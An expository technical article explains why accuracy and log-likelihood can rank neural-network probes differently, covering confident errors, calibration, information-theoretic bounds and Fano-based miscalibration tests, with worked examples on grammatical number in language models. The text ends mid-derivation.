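# Log-likelihood and accuracy as scores for probes: why they disagree and what confident errors do

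## Probes, accuracy and log-likelihood

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the grammatical number of a word or the truth of a statement, from a neural network's internal activations, leaving the network unchanged. Probing is a common way to investigate what a network has encoded about its input. For each example, a probe typically outputs a probability for every label, and researchers summarize these outputs in one score. The usual score is accuracy, the share of examples on which the most probable label is correct. The main alternative is log-likelihood, which depends on how much probability the probe gave the true label.

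Accuracy and log-likelihood often move together, but they can disagree sharply. A few wrong predictions made with near certainty barely change accuracy, but they can make an accurate probe look worthless by log-likelihood.

### Singular or plural

A language model reading "the dogs slept" converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and revises that list at every layer. The representation of an input at a given layer, written R, is the vector of activations that the network produces for it at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers, each such vector has 4,096 entries, none of which is labelled "plural". To find out whether the vector for "dogs" encodes that the word is plural, a researcher collects vectors for many nouns already known to be singular or plural, trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest.

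Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran this experiment on 25 models. Their English corpus contains 19,830 singular and 7,281 plural nouns, along with verbs and adjectives, and their probe assigns each word one of eight inflectional labels, including singular and plural. When a model splits a word into pieces, they use the vector of the last piece. On Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, a linear probe correctly labelled 97.7% of the singular test nouns and 98.9% of the plural ones, averaged over the layers.

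Researchers treat such a figure as evidence about the network because the probe receives nothing but the vector. If it can predict the grammatical number of nouns outside its training data, something in the vector must vary with number. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. They attached a probe to each block of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained it to predict the category of the picture. The error fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, and Alain and Bengio concluded that deeper layers make the categories easier to separate with a linear rule.

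Researchers agree less on what else a good score shows. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, found that they take it to show the quality of a representation, the readability of the information in it or its extractability, often without defining these words. They interpret low scores in a similarly loose way, to mean that the property is absent or that it is present but unusable. A probe also detects only a correlation between vector and property, so a high score doesn't show whether the network uses the property in its own computation. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that BERT, an early model, relies on linear representations of number in agreement tasks, though establishing this took more than a probe's score.

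### From a vector to a probability

A linear probe for two labels has one weight for each entry of the vector, plus a constant called the bias. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

z = w·r + b

Here r is the vector for one word, w the list of weights and b the bias. The score z can be any real number. Suppose that positive scores favour "plural". Logistic regression, the standard method for fitting such a probe, treats z as the log-odds of plural, meaning the logarithm of the probability of plural divided by the probability of singular. Solving for the probability gives the sigmoid function:

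p(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) compute a score of 0.833 from six features of a film review, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The score is the log-odds in natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. One nat is 1.443 bits, so the score is 1.20 bits, which corresponds to odds of 2^1.20 to 1, or about 2.3 to 1. With more than two labels, the probe computes one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

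The probe picks the label with the largest probability. With two labels, it picks "plural" whenever p(plural) exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above zero. Multiplying every weight and the bias by ten raises the score of 0.833 to 8.33 and the probability from 0.70 to 0.9998. No score changes sign, so the decisions and the accuracy stay the same. But if "plural" was the wrong label, the probability of the true one falls from 0.30 to 0.0002.

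Accuracy does not require probabilities. Li and Subramani's linear probe is a ridge regression, whose outputs need not lie between 0 and 1 or add up to 1. We can measure its accuracy by taking the largest output as its answer, but to compute a log-likelihood we would first need a rule for turning the outputs into probabilities.

### Accuracy and the majority baseline

Belinkov asks how to interpret a probe that scores 87.8. The score means little without a comparison, and the simplest is the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Always answering "singular" is right for 73% of Li and Subramani's English nouns, so a singular/plural probe with 75% accuracy on them would have extracted very little.

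In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) report that their probe for Latin averaged slightly over 65% accuracy across grammatical attributes. The majority baseline also averaged 65%, so accuracy alone made the probe look better than it was. A measure they had built on log-likelihood was roughly zero for the same data, and they gave it priority in their analysis for that reason.

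Chinese is a more extreme case because it seldom marks plurals on nouns. Li and Subramani's Chinese test set contains 3,947 singular nouns and three plural ones, so always answering "singular" would be 99.9% accurate. Their linear probe on a small Chinese-only model labelled 95.8% of the singulars correctly and none of the plurals. High accuracy on those nouns is almost no evidence of whether the model encodes number.

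### Log loss and label entropy

Log loss scores the probabilities themselves. For each held-out example, take the probability that the probe gave to the true label, take its logarithm and reverse the sign; log loss is the average of these penalties:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(yᵢ | rᵢ)

In this formula, N is the number of examples, yᵢ is the true label of example i, rᵢ is its vector, and q is the probability from the probe. Machine-learning papers also call this quantity cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. A lower log loss is better and means a higher log-likelihood. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits.

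| Probability given to the true label | Penalty in bits | Decision, with two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | right |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | tie |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | wrong |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | wrong |
| 0.0001 | 13.29 | wrong |

Accuracy scores the last three rows the same. In bits, the penalty for the last row is four times that for the first of the three, and as large as the total for 87 correct predictions at 0.9. A confident error is a wrong prediction that gave the true label a very low probability. For a two-label linear probe, if the log-odds favour the wrong label by s bits, the penalty is log₂(1 + 2^s), which is almost exactly s when s is more than a few bits. The penalty therefore keeps growing as a vector lies further on the wrong side of the boundary.

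If a probe assigns probability zero to the true label, the penalty is infinite, and one such case makes the average infinite. Software usually prevents this by setting a floor on the probability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), a study with a three-class probe, uses a floor of 10^−15, which caps the penalty for one example at about 50 bits. The average can still depend on the floor the programmer chose.

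Log loss needs a baseline as much as accuracy does. The natural one is the label entropy, written H(Y): the log loss of the best predictor that knows only how common each label is. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the standard formula, here with y for the label:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For the English nouns, such a predictor assigns 0.73 to singular and 0.27 to plural for every noun. Its log loss is 0.45 bits on each singular noun and 1.90 bits on each plural, for an average of 0.84 bits. A probe with a log loss of 0.30 bits has therefore removed 0.54 bits of uncertainty about the label, and a probe above 0.84 does worse than a predictor that ignores the vector. For the Chinese nouns, the label entropy is only 0.009 bits, so there was almost no uncertainty for a probe to remove. Pimentel and colleagues use the gap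 between label entropy and log loss to estimate mutual information, which is how much a representation reveals about a label.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A probe's probabilities can be taken at face value if they are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the definition with a classifier that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8. If it is calibrated, about 80 of them are right. A calibrated predictor is not necessarily useful. The constant predictor that assigns 0.73 to singular for every noun is calibrated on the English data, but it does not distinguish singular nouns from plural ones.

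Overconfidence is miscalibration in which the stated probabilities are more extreme than the frequencies. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that outputs 0.9 for cases in which the label is correct 80% of the time. At a stated 0.9, the penalty is 0.15 bits for four cases in five and 3.32 bits for the fifth, an average of 0.79 bits. Stating 0.8 would lower the average to 0.72 bits, the lowest possible with a single probability for all those cases, so mild overconfidence adds little to the penalty. At a stated 0.9999, the average is 2.66 bits, more than three times the label entropy of the English nouns, although the accuracy is still 80%.

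Log loss thus depends on both how well the probe separates the labels and how well its probabilities match the frequencies. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that expected log loss reaches its minimum only when the classifier reproduces the true conditional probabilities. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct label gets the highest probability.

### Why the scoring uses held-out data

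Both scores are nearly meaningless on the examples used to train the probe. A linear probe on 4,096-entry vectors has 4,097 adjustable numbers, so with 4,097 or fewer training words it can generally fit any assignment of two labels, even a random one. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from a probe with that much freedom would be uninformative. Training log loss is especially misleading because, once the probe classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights pushes the loss towards zero without changing any decisions.

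Researchers therefore set aside some labelled examples and compute the score on those. If the examples are drawn independently from the distribution of interest, then by the law of large numbers the probe's average penalty and accuracy on them approach its expected log loss and expected accuracy as the number of examples grows. Confident errors are rare but carry large penalties, so log loss can be unsteady on a small test set even when accuracy looks stable.

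If trials built on the same passage appear in both the training and test data, a probe could score well by recognising the passage. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) therefore keeps such trials together when it trains a nine-way logistic-regression probe on four fifths of its data and tests it on the remaining fifth. As a check, the same procedure on shuffled labels gave accuracies of 10.1% and 11.6% for two sizes of model, close to the 11.1% expected by chance.

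Words that appear in both the training and held-out examples cause a similar difficulty. Li and Subramani gave every distinct word form a random label and trained a second probe on those labels. At the lowest layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary probe reached 91.2% accuracy on held-out examples, but the random-label probe came within about four percentage points of it. Much of the ordinary probe's accuracy at that layer could therefore reflect memorised word forms. A quarter of the way up the network, the ordinary probe reached 97.1%, and the gap between the probes widened to 52 points.

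### When the scores disagree

Suppose two probes label 100 English nouns as singular or plural. The first gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 every time and is right on 90 nouns, so its average log loss is 0.47 bits. The second gives its chosen label 0.9999 every time and is right on 95, but its loss is 13.29 bits on each of its five errors, which raises its average to 0.66 bits. The second probe is more accurate but has the worse log-likelihood. If the probes were trained on two layers of the same network, a researcher looking for the layer that best encodes number would choose a different layer depending on the score.

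Such reversals occur in practice. During part of an image classifier's training, Guo and colleagues saw its test error fall from 29% to 27% while its test log loss got worse. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues added entries of a representation to their probe one at a time, and continued after log-likelihood had begun to decline because later entries could still raise accuracy. Current papers also differ in which score they use. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* reports accuracy for its probes, while *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* fits a separate model to turn its probe's raw scores into probabilities and then selects layers by log loss. Researchers therefore need to know which score to rely on, and for which conclusions, when accuracy and log-likelihood rank probes or representations differently.

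## How log-likelihood gives a lower bound on mutual information

The main argument for scoring probes by log-likelihood comes from information theory. Label entropy minus log loss, called the information estimate, is in expectation a lower bound on the mutual information between label and representation. The derivation of this bound also shows why the estimate can be far too low.

### Mutual information

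Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a label Y and a representation R:

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

H(Y) is the label entropy. The conditional entropy H(Y|R) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who sees the vector and knows the true probability of every label given that vector. It equals the average of −log₂ p(y|r) over all pairs of label and vector, where p(y|r) is that true probability.

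Suppose the vectors of the English nouns from the earlier example, 27% of which are plural, fall into two clusters. The first cluster holds 75% of the nouns, and 4% of these are plural. The second holds the other 25%, and 96% of these are plural. Knowing a noun's cluster leaves an average of 0.24 bits of uncertainty about whether it is plural, so the mutual information is 0.84 − 0.24 = 0.60 bits. The best possible rule, which predicts "singular" in the first cluster and "plural" in the second, is right 96% of the time.

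Mutual information is never negative, because someone who knows the true probabilities can't become more uncertain on average by seeing the vector. It also can't exceed the label entropy, which is the total uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector.

### Deriving the bound

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(y|r) for a real network. A probe supplies its own probabilities, q(y|r), and for any label and vector we can write its penalty as a sum:

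−log₂ q(y|r) = −log₂ p(y|r) + log₂ [p(y|r) / q(y|r)]

Now average each term over labels and vectors drawn from the true distribution. The left side becomes the probe's expected log loss. The first term on the right becomes H(Y|R). The second becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the probe's, averaged over vectors:

expected log loss = H(Y|R) + KL(p‖q)

KL divergence is the average extra penalty, in bits, for predicting with q when the labels follow p. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It can't be negative because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, so the average of log₂(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, which is at most log₂ 1 = 0.

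The divergence is not symmetric, and it penalizes overconfidence more than excessive caution. If the true probability of a label is 0.04 and the probe assigns it 0.0001, the extra penalty averages 0.29 bits. If the two probabilities are swapped, it averages 0.06 bits.

Subtracting both sides from the label entropy gives the bound, which Pimentel and colleagues derive in the same way:

H(Y) − expected log loss = I(Y;R) − KL(p‖q) ≤ I(Y;R)

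Three probes on the two-cluster nouns show the effect. All of them follow the best rule, and the mutual information is 0.60 bits throughout.

| Probability given to the chosen label | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Information estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 96% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.9999 | 96% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 1 − 10^−9 | 96% | 1.20 | 0.95 | −0.35 |

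### Why a low estimate is ambiguous

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, write the same decomposition with the log loss on its own:

log loss = H(Y) − I(Y;R) + KL(p‖q)

The label entropy is the same for every representation and every probe, so the log loss depends on two unknowns, how much information the representation carries about the label and how well the probe fits. We can't determine both from the log loss alone. For example, a log loss of 0.53 bits could come from the second probe in the table, which is overconfident about well-separated clusters, or from a perfectly fitted probe on a poorer representation, where even the best rule is only 88% accurate.

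Zhu and Rudzicz argue that a low loss may mean either that the representation is rich in information or that the probe has learned the task. John Hewitt and Percy Liang had raised this worry in 2019, and Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed it as a false dichotomy. For a single representation, the algebra supports Pimentel and colleagues, because a probe's expected loss can't fall below H(Y|R) however well it learns the task. A high estimate of mutual information therefore does require information in the vectors. But the difference in loss between two representations combines a difference in information with a difference in how well the probes fit. Neither KL term can be computed, because both depend on the unknown true distribution.

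Zhu and Rudzicz therefore recommend controls, in which a researcher trains a second probe on randomised labels or randomised vectors and measures how much better the original probe does. The two probes' errors cancel only if both probes fit their true distributions about equally well.

Zhu and Rudzicz tested the two kinds of control on part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish, using a multilingual version of BERT and more than 10,000 probe configurations. Hewitt and Liang's criterion, which uses accuracy and random labels, had a rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.16 with the criterion of Pimentel and colleagues, which uses log loss and altered vectors. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single control had a similar correlation, 0.06 to 0.18. But all these correlations are low, since 1 means identical rankings. They are better evidence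 that accuracy and log loss ranked the configurations very differently.

### Negative estimates

An information estimate is negative in expectation whenever the KL divergence exceeds the mutual information. A negative estimate means only that the probe predicted the labels worse than the label frequencies alone would. It is still a valid lower bound, but it tells us nothing new because mutual information can't be negative.

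McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, estimated the mutual information between paired news articles as the log loss of a model of one article alone minus the log loss of a model that was also given the other article. The estimate was 120 bits for related articles. After they shuffled the pairs at random, the true value should have been close to zero, but the estimate was −2.38 bits because the irrelevant article made the second model's predictions slightly worse.

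The sign can also depend on the method used to predict from the vectors. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the vectors at each layer of a language model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They scored a linear probe trained for each layer and the model's own output layer, applied without retraining, against the same label-frequency baseline. In early layers, the probe scored above the baseline and the output layer scored below it. Both used the same vectors, so the output layer's negative score can't mean that the information was missing. Dai and colleagues suggest that early vectors are not yet in a form that suits the output layer.

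A researcher could report zero instead of a negative value, since a predictor based on label frequencies is always available. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues go further and report a running maximum over the sets of vector entries they tried. These corrections remove impossible values but also hide how badly a probe fits.

### Normalisation

The size of an estimate in bits depends on the label entropy. Dividing by that entropy gives the normalised information estimate, which is 1 for a probe that always gives the true label probability 1, and 0 for one that only matches the label frequencies. The normalised estimate has no minimum, and in expectation it is a lower bound on the fraction of the label entropy that the representation could remove.

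Normalising by label entropy can change how properties rank. For English, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that BERT's vectors held 3.38 bits about a word's part of speech and 4.03 bits about its grammatical relation to another word. Grammatical relations have more possible labels and a higher label entropy, 4.48 bits against 3.61, so the estimates are 94% of the entropy for part of speech and 90% for grammatical relations. Across their eleven languages, the averages were 88% and 80%.

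These percentages measure something different from accuracy. In the two-cluster example, the perfectly fitted probe is 96% accurate, but its normalised estimate is 0.71. The estimate is also sensitive to single confident errors when one label dominates. On the 3,950 Chinese nouns, giving the correct label a probability of 0.0001 on just one noun lowers the estimate by more than a third.

### What a finite test set adds

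The bound holds for the expected log loss, which we can only estimate from a test set. By chance, the estimated bound can exceed the true mutual information. Suppose we test the probe that outputs 0.9999 on 100 of the two-cluster nouns. It makes four errors on average, but about 9% of such test sets contain at most one error. On those sets, the estimate is at least 0.71 bits, although the mutual information is only 0.60 bits.

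McAllester and Stratos give a general margin of error. If no single penalty can exceed F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over N test examples lies within

F × √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the expected log loss. They work in nats, but the margin scales with F, so stating F in bits gives a margin in bits. With 5,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.019. A floor of 10^−15 on the probabilities, which caps penalties at about 50 bits, gives a margin of 0.96 bits, more than the entire label entropy of the English nouns. Raising the floor to 0.001 cuts it to 0.19 bits. The same formula applies to accuracy with F = 1, giving a margin of 1.9 percentage points. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a probe that rarely makes confident errors will usually land much closer.

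The label entropy is also an estimate. If a researcher fits the label frequencies on one set of examples and scores them on another, the result is a log loss, which in expectation is at or above the true label entropy. As McAllester and Stratos point out, subtracting the probe's log loss from it is then no longer guaranteed to give a lower bound on the mutual information. This hardly matters for a two-way label, because with all 27,111 English nouns the sampling error in the label entropy is about 0.004 bits. It matters more for labels with many rare values.

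### The case for the best probe

Pimentel and colleagues argued that a researcher who wants to know the mutual information should use the best probe available, however complex. Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so the one with the lowest expected log loss gives the tightest bound. Researchers have often preferred simple probes, on the grounds that a complex one might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the representation encodes.

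For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks with varying depth, width and regularisation, chose the one with the lowest log loss on validation data, and measured its log loss on separate test data. Choosing on the test data would have favoured probes that scored well on it by chance. The bound gets tighter only when a probe's probabilities are closer to the true ones, not whenever the probe is bigger, despite the argument's heading, "Bigger Probes are Better". A bigger probe that overfits a small training set gives a looser bound, as does a more accurate one that is badly overconfident.

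Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. A vector that reflects both the word and its context should hold at least as much information about part of speech as one that reflects the word alone. In six of the eleven languages, however, the estimate for BERT was lower, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attributed this to the probes fitting BERT's vectors less closely than fastText's. The difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference between the true values, so even carefully selected probes can rank two representations wrongly.

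### The sentence already holds the information

The argument for the best probe leads to an awkward result. Pimentel and colleagues proved in the same paper that a representation holds exactly as much information about the label as the sentence it was computed from, if different sentences always produce different vectors. It can't hold more because of the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that no computation on a variable can increase its mutual information with a label. Nor can it hold less, since in principle someone could recover the sentence from the vector.

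If BERT gives every sentence a different representation, its representations have exactly the same mutual information with any label as the raw text does. The same is true of any other network that keeps sentences distinct, even an untrained one. As the probe improves, its estimate gets closer to this shared value, which depends on the language and not on the network.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the vectors are distinct. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers, the design most current language models use. For almost all parameter settings, different prompts give different vectors at the last token, and training by gradient descent does not change that. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models and found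 no two identical. From the vectors at every position, their algorithm reconstructed all of the 20-token prompts they tried on the older model GPT-2 Small. A vector in such a model depends only on the text up to its own position, so it contains the same information as that text rather than the whole sentence.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. That is correct for exact vectors but has limited practical use. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two vectors were only 0.001 apart, and a probe trained on a few thousand examples may be unable to use a difference that small. Rounding can also erase it. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no identical vectors in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but some at 4 bits.

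### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, accept the theorem and respond by measuring something else. Ordinary mutual information describes someone who already knows the true probability of every label given every vector. Anyone training a probe has to learn those probabilities from a limited number of examples, and a good representation makes this easier. They therefore define the information available to a learner that starts with a prior, meaning initial beliefs about the probe's parameters, and updates it on a dataset d of N labelled examples:

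Bayesian mutual information = H_θ(Y | d) − H_θ(Y | R, d)

Both terms are expected log losses on new examples. In the first, the learner predicts from what it has learned about label frequencies, and in the second it is also given the vector. The subscript θ indicates that the probabilities come from the learner.

The data-processing inequality does not hold for Bayesian mutual information. Pimentel and Cotterell give an example in which a label depends on how far a number lies from its mean, and the learner does not know the mean. Subtracting the mean beforehand does not increase the ordinary mutual information, but the learner no longer has to estimate the mean, so the Bayesian mutual information rises. Similarly, a network can make a sentence more informative to a learner with limited data.

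Bayesian mutual information can also legitimately be negative. In another of the paper's examples, two variables are independent, but the learner's prior favours their being equal. If both are fair coin flips and the learner gives a match a probability of 2/3, its log loss on the first coin is 1 bit without the second coin and 1.08 bits with it. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.08 bits, because seeing the second coin makes the learner's predictions worse.

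As the dataset grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner's possible beliefs include the truth. Otherwise it approaches V-information, the information available to a restricted family of probes. How quickly it rises depends on the representation. Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes in four languages, on datasets ranging from one example to a whole corpus. For English grammatical relations, BERT and two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, gave negative values when examples were scarce, while fastText gave positive ones. With more data, ALBERT overtook the rest. Random vectors, one per word, identify the word just as fastText vectors do, so they hold the same ordinary mutual information, but the probes needed far more examples to extract it.

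A full Bayesian calculation was impractical for these neural probes, so Pimentel and Cotterell used the single most probable set of parameters, found by ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. In effect, they plotted the familiar information estimate at different training-set sizes. Under their framework, however, a poor fit is part of what the learner could or couldn't extract from the representation, rather than an error in measuring it. The result therefore depends on the representation, probe, prior and dataset together. If a probe finds the right clusters but assigns too much probability to its predictions, its Bayesian mutual information can still be negative, and another training method might make it positive without any change to the vectors.

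## How far accuracy and log-likelihood can diverge

Suppose a researcher tests two probes on a property with two equally common labels, so that the label entropy is 1 bit. Probe A is right on 90% of held-out examples and always gives its chosen label a probability of 99.9%. Probe B is right on only 80% but always states 80%. Their information estimates are:

A: 1 − (0.9 × 0.0014 + 0.1 × 9.97) = 0.002 bits

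B: 1 − (0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32) = 0.278 bits

Probe A makes half as many mistakes as probe B, yet the log-likelihood estimate of the information it extracts is almost zero. Its correct predictions add almost no loss, but each error adds 9.97 bits, which brings its average loss close to the label entropy. If it made the same decisions with 99.99% confidence, the estimate would fall to −0.33 bits. At 90% confidence, which matches its accuracy, the estimate would be 0.531 bits. Probe A scores below probe B once its stated confidence passes about 99.3%.

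### The range at a given accuracy

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, worked out which information estimates are possible at a given accuracy. Let a be the accuracy and C the number of labels, and suppose the probe never gives a true label a probability below ε. In bits, their Theorem 2 is:

H(Y) − a log₂ C − (1 − a) log₂(1/ε) ≤ information estimate ≤ H(Y) − (1 − a)

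The proof bounds the penalty separately for right and wrong predictions. When the probe is right, the true label has the largest of C probabilities that add up to 1, so its probability is at least 1/C and the penalty is between 0 and log₂ C. When the probe is wrong, some other label has at least as much probability as the true one. The true label's probability is therefore at most 1/2, and by assumption at least ε, so the penalty is between 1 bit and log₂(1/ε). Weighting these bounds by the accuracy a and the error rate 1 − a gives the smallest and largest possible log loss, and subtracting each from the label entropy gives the theorem.

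For a probe with 90% accuracy on two balanced labels, the upper limit is 0.9 bits for any value of ε. The lower limit is −0.90 bits if ε is 0.001, and −4.88 bits if ε is 10^−15, the software floor mentioned earlier. Each tenfold decrease in ε lowers it by another 0.33 bits. At any accuracy below 100%, the lower limit falls without bound as ε approaches zero.

Ordinary overconfidence is enough to make accuracy and the estimate diverge widely. Probe A is equally confident whether right or wrong, and as its confidence grows, its estimate falls indefinitely while staying only about 0.9 bits above the lower limit. Some probes of BERT have combined high accuracy with negative estimates. Choi and colleagues say an example with a large divergence would be unlikely in practice. That is fair for a probe at the lower limit itself, which would barely favour the true label whenever it was right and be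 almost certain whenever it was wrong.

### What accuracy guarantees

Probe A's decisions are plainly informative, and we can say how informative without looking at its probabilities. The tool is Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s. Applied to a probe, it gives the Fano bound, the least mutual information that a given accuracy implies:

I(Y;R) ≥ H(Y) − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂(C − 1)

Here h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability a.

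The usual proof, found for example in *Quantum information theory*, adds a variable that records whether the guess was wrong. Given the guess, learning whether it is right provides at most h(a) bits. No uncertainty remains if it is right, but if it is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − a of cases, the label is one of the C − 1 others, and identifying it takes at most log₂(C − 1) more bits. The remaining uncertainty H(Y|R) is therefore at most h(a) + (1 − a) log₂(C − 1), and subtracting this from H(Y) gives the bound.

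The bound also follows from the one for log loss. Keep the probe's decisions, discard its probabilities, and replace them with a for the chosen label and an equal share of 1 − a for each of the others. The log loss of this simplified probe is

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(C − 1)] = h(a) + (1 − a) log₂(C − 1)

The Fano bound is the information estimate a probe would have if it always stated its own accuracy as its confidence. Like any probe's information estimate, it is in expectation a lower bound on the mutual information. The Fano bound is 0.531 bits for probe A. Probe B already states its accuracy as its confidence, so its Fano bound equals its information estimate of 0.278 bits.

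The amount of information that a given accuracy guarantees depends on the number of labels. With balanced labels, 90% accuracy guarantees 0.53 bits for two labels, 2.54 for ten and 5.51 for a hundred, which are 53%, 76% and 83% of the label entropy. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers to identify what a person saw from brain recordings and use the accuracy to measure the information in a brain region. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, object that accuracy has an arbitrary scale because it depends on how many classes the experimenter chose and which ones. They prefer mutual information for comparing studies, but warn that the value obtained from Fano's inequality may be "a vast underestimate".

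With unbalanced labels, the bound can be negative. The label entropy of the Chinese nouns described earlier, nearly all of them singular, is 0.009 bits. A singular/plural probe with 99% accuracy on them has a Fano bound of −0.07 bits, so its accuracy doesn't guarantee any information about the label. A researcher with the full table of true labels against guesses can instead compute the mutual information between the two directly, which Zheng and Benjamini report is common in brain imaging. The result is never negative, and it is higher when the errors follow a pattern that accuracy ignores, such as when a probe confuses only two of its ten labels.

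### Two tests for miscalibration

Comparing the information estimate with the Fano bound tests the probe's stated probabilities, because only the estimate depends on them. If the estimate is below the bound, the probe is miscalibrated.

To see why, write S for the list of probabilities that a probe states for an example. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an identity that for log loss becomes:

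expected log loss = H(Y) − I(Y;S) + miscalibration

I(Y;S) is the information about the label in the stated probabilities. To calculate the miscalibration term, we group the examples for which the probe states the same probabilities, take the KL divergence from each group's actual label frequencies to those probabilities, and average the divergences. The term is zero only for a calibrated probe. An earlier form of the identity came from weather forecasting, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended it from one score to a family that includes log loss.

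In the previous section, the information estimate differed from the true mutual information by a KL divergence. The identity also splits this divergence into miscalibration and information that the vectors contain but the probe's outputs have lost, for instance because a linear probe can't use it. Adjusting the probe's probabilities afterwards can remove only the miscalibration.

Rearranging the identity shows that the expected information estimate equals I(Y;S) minus the miscalibration. The probe chooses the class with the largest entry in S, so I(Y;S) is at least as large as the Fano bound. If the expected estimate is below the Fano bound, the miscalibration must therefore be at least as large as the gap between them. For probe A, this gap is 0.531 − 0.002 = 0.529 bits.

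The label entropy appears in both quantities and cancels, which makes the test easy to apply to published results. It needs only the accuracy and the log loss, measured on the same examples. A probe fails if

log loss > h(a) + (1 − a) log₂(C − 1)

Probe A fails because its log loss of 0.998 bits is above the threshold of 0.469 bits. A probe can fail by being either overconfident or underconfident, and the failure alone doesn't show which. For example, a probe that is right 90% of the time but always assigns 60% probability to its answer has a log loss of 0.80 bits, and it fails because it is underconfident.

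Passing the test does not show that a probe is calibrated. For example, a probe might state 99.9% confidence on four fifths of the examples and always be right there, but be badly overconfident on the remaining fifth, stating 90% and being right only half the time. Its accuracy would be 90% and its information estimate 0.65 bits, well above the Fano bound.

Small failures can also be due to chance on a finite test set. For example, a perfectly calibrated probe that always states 90% might be right on 95 of 100 test examples. Its log loss would then be 0.31 bits, and the threshold at 95% accuracy is 0.29, so it would fail by about 0.02 bits. A gap of half a bit, like probe A's, is unlikely to be due to chance on a test set of any reasonable size.

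A cruder test requires only the log loss. If every true label received a probability of at least 1/C, no penalty could exceed log₂ C, so the average couldn't either. A log loss above log₂ C therefore proves that some true labels received less than chance probability. This follows from arithmetic on the test set, so unlike the Fano test, it needs no allowance for sampling. It also rules out underconfidence as the explanation, since the least confident probe gives every label 1/C and has a log loss of exactly log₂ C.

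With two labels the conclusion is less informative, because any wrong prediction gives the true label a probability below 1/2. With more labels, a probe can be wrong and still give the true label more than chance, so the result tells us something about how bad the errors were. If we also know the accuracy, we can use the reasoning behind Theorem 2 to be more precise. Suppose a probe for ten labels has 90% accuracy and an average log loss of 4 bits. Each correct prediction has a log loss of at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The errors must then have an average log loss of at least (4 − 0.9 × 3.32)/0.1, or about 10 bits, which corresponds to a probability below 0.001 for the true label. We can therefore infer from the accuracy and log loss alone that the probe made confident errors.

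The Fano threshold is never higher than log₂ C, so any probe that fails the cruder test also fails the Fano test. The converse is false, because Probe A fails only the Fano test when its stated confidence is 99.9% and its log loss is just under 1 bit. At 99.99% it fails both.

### Why equal accuracy can hide different information

The Fano bound is a minimum, and the true information can be considerably higher. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved that the error rate of the best possible classifier is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. Turned around, this gives an upper limit on the information:

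I(Y;R) ≤ H(Y) − 2(1 − a*)

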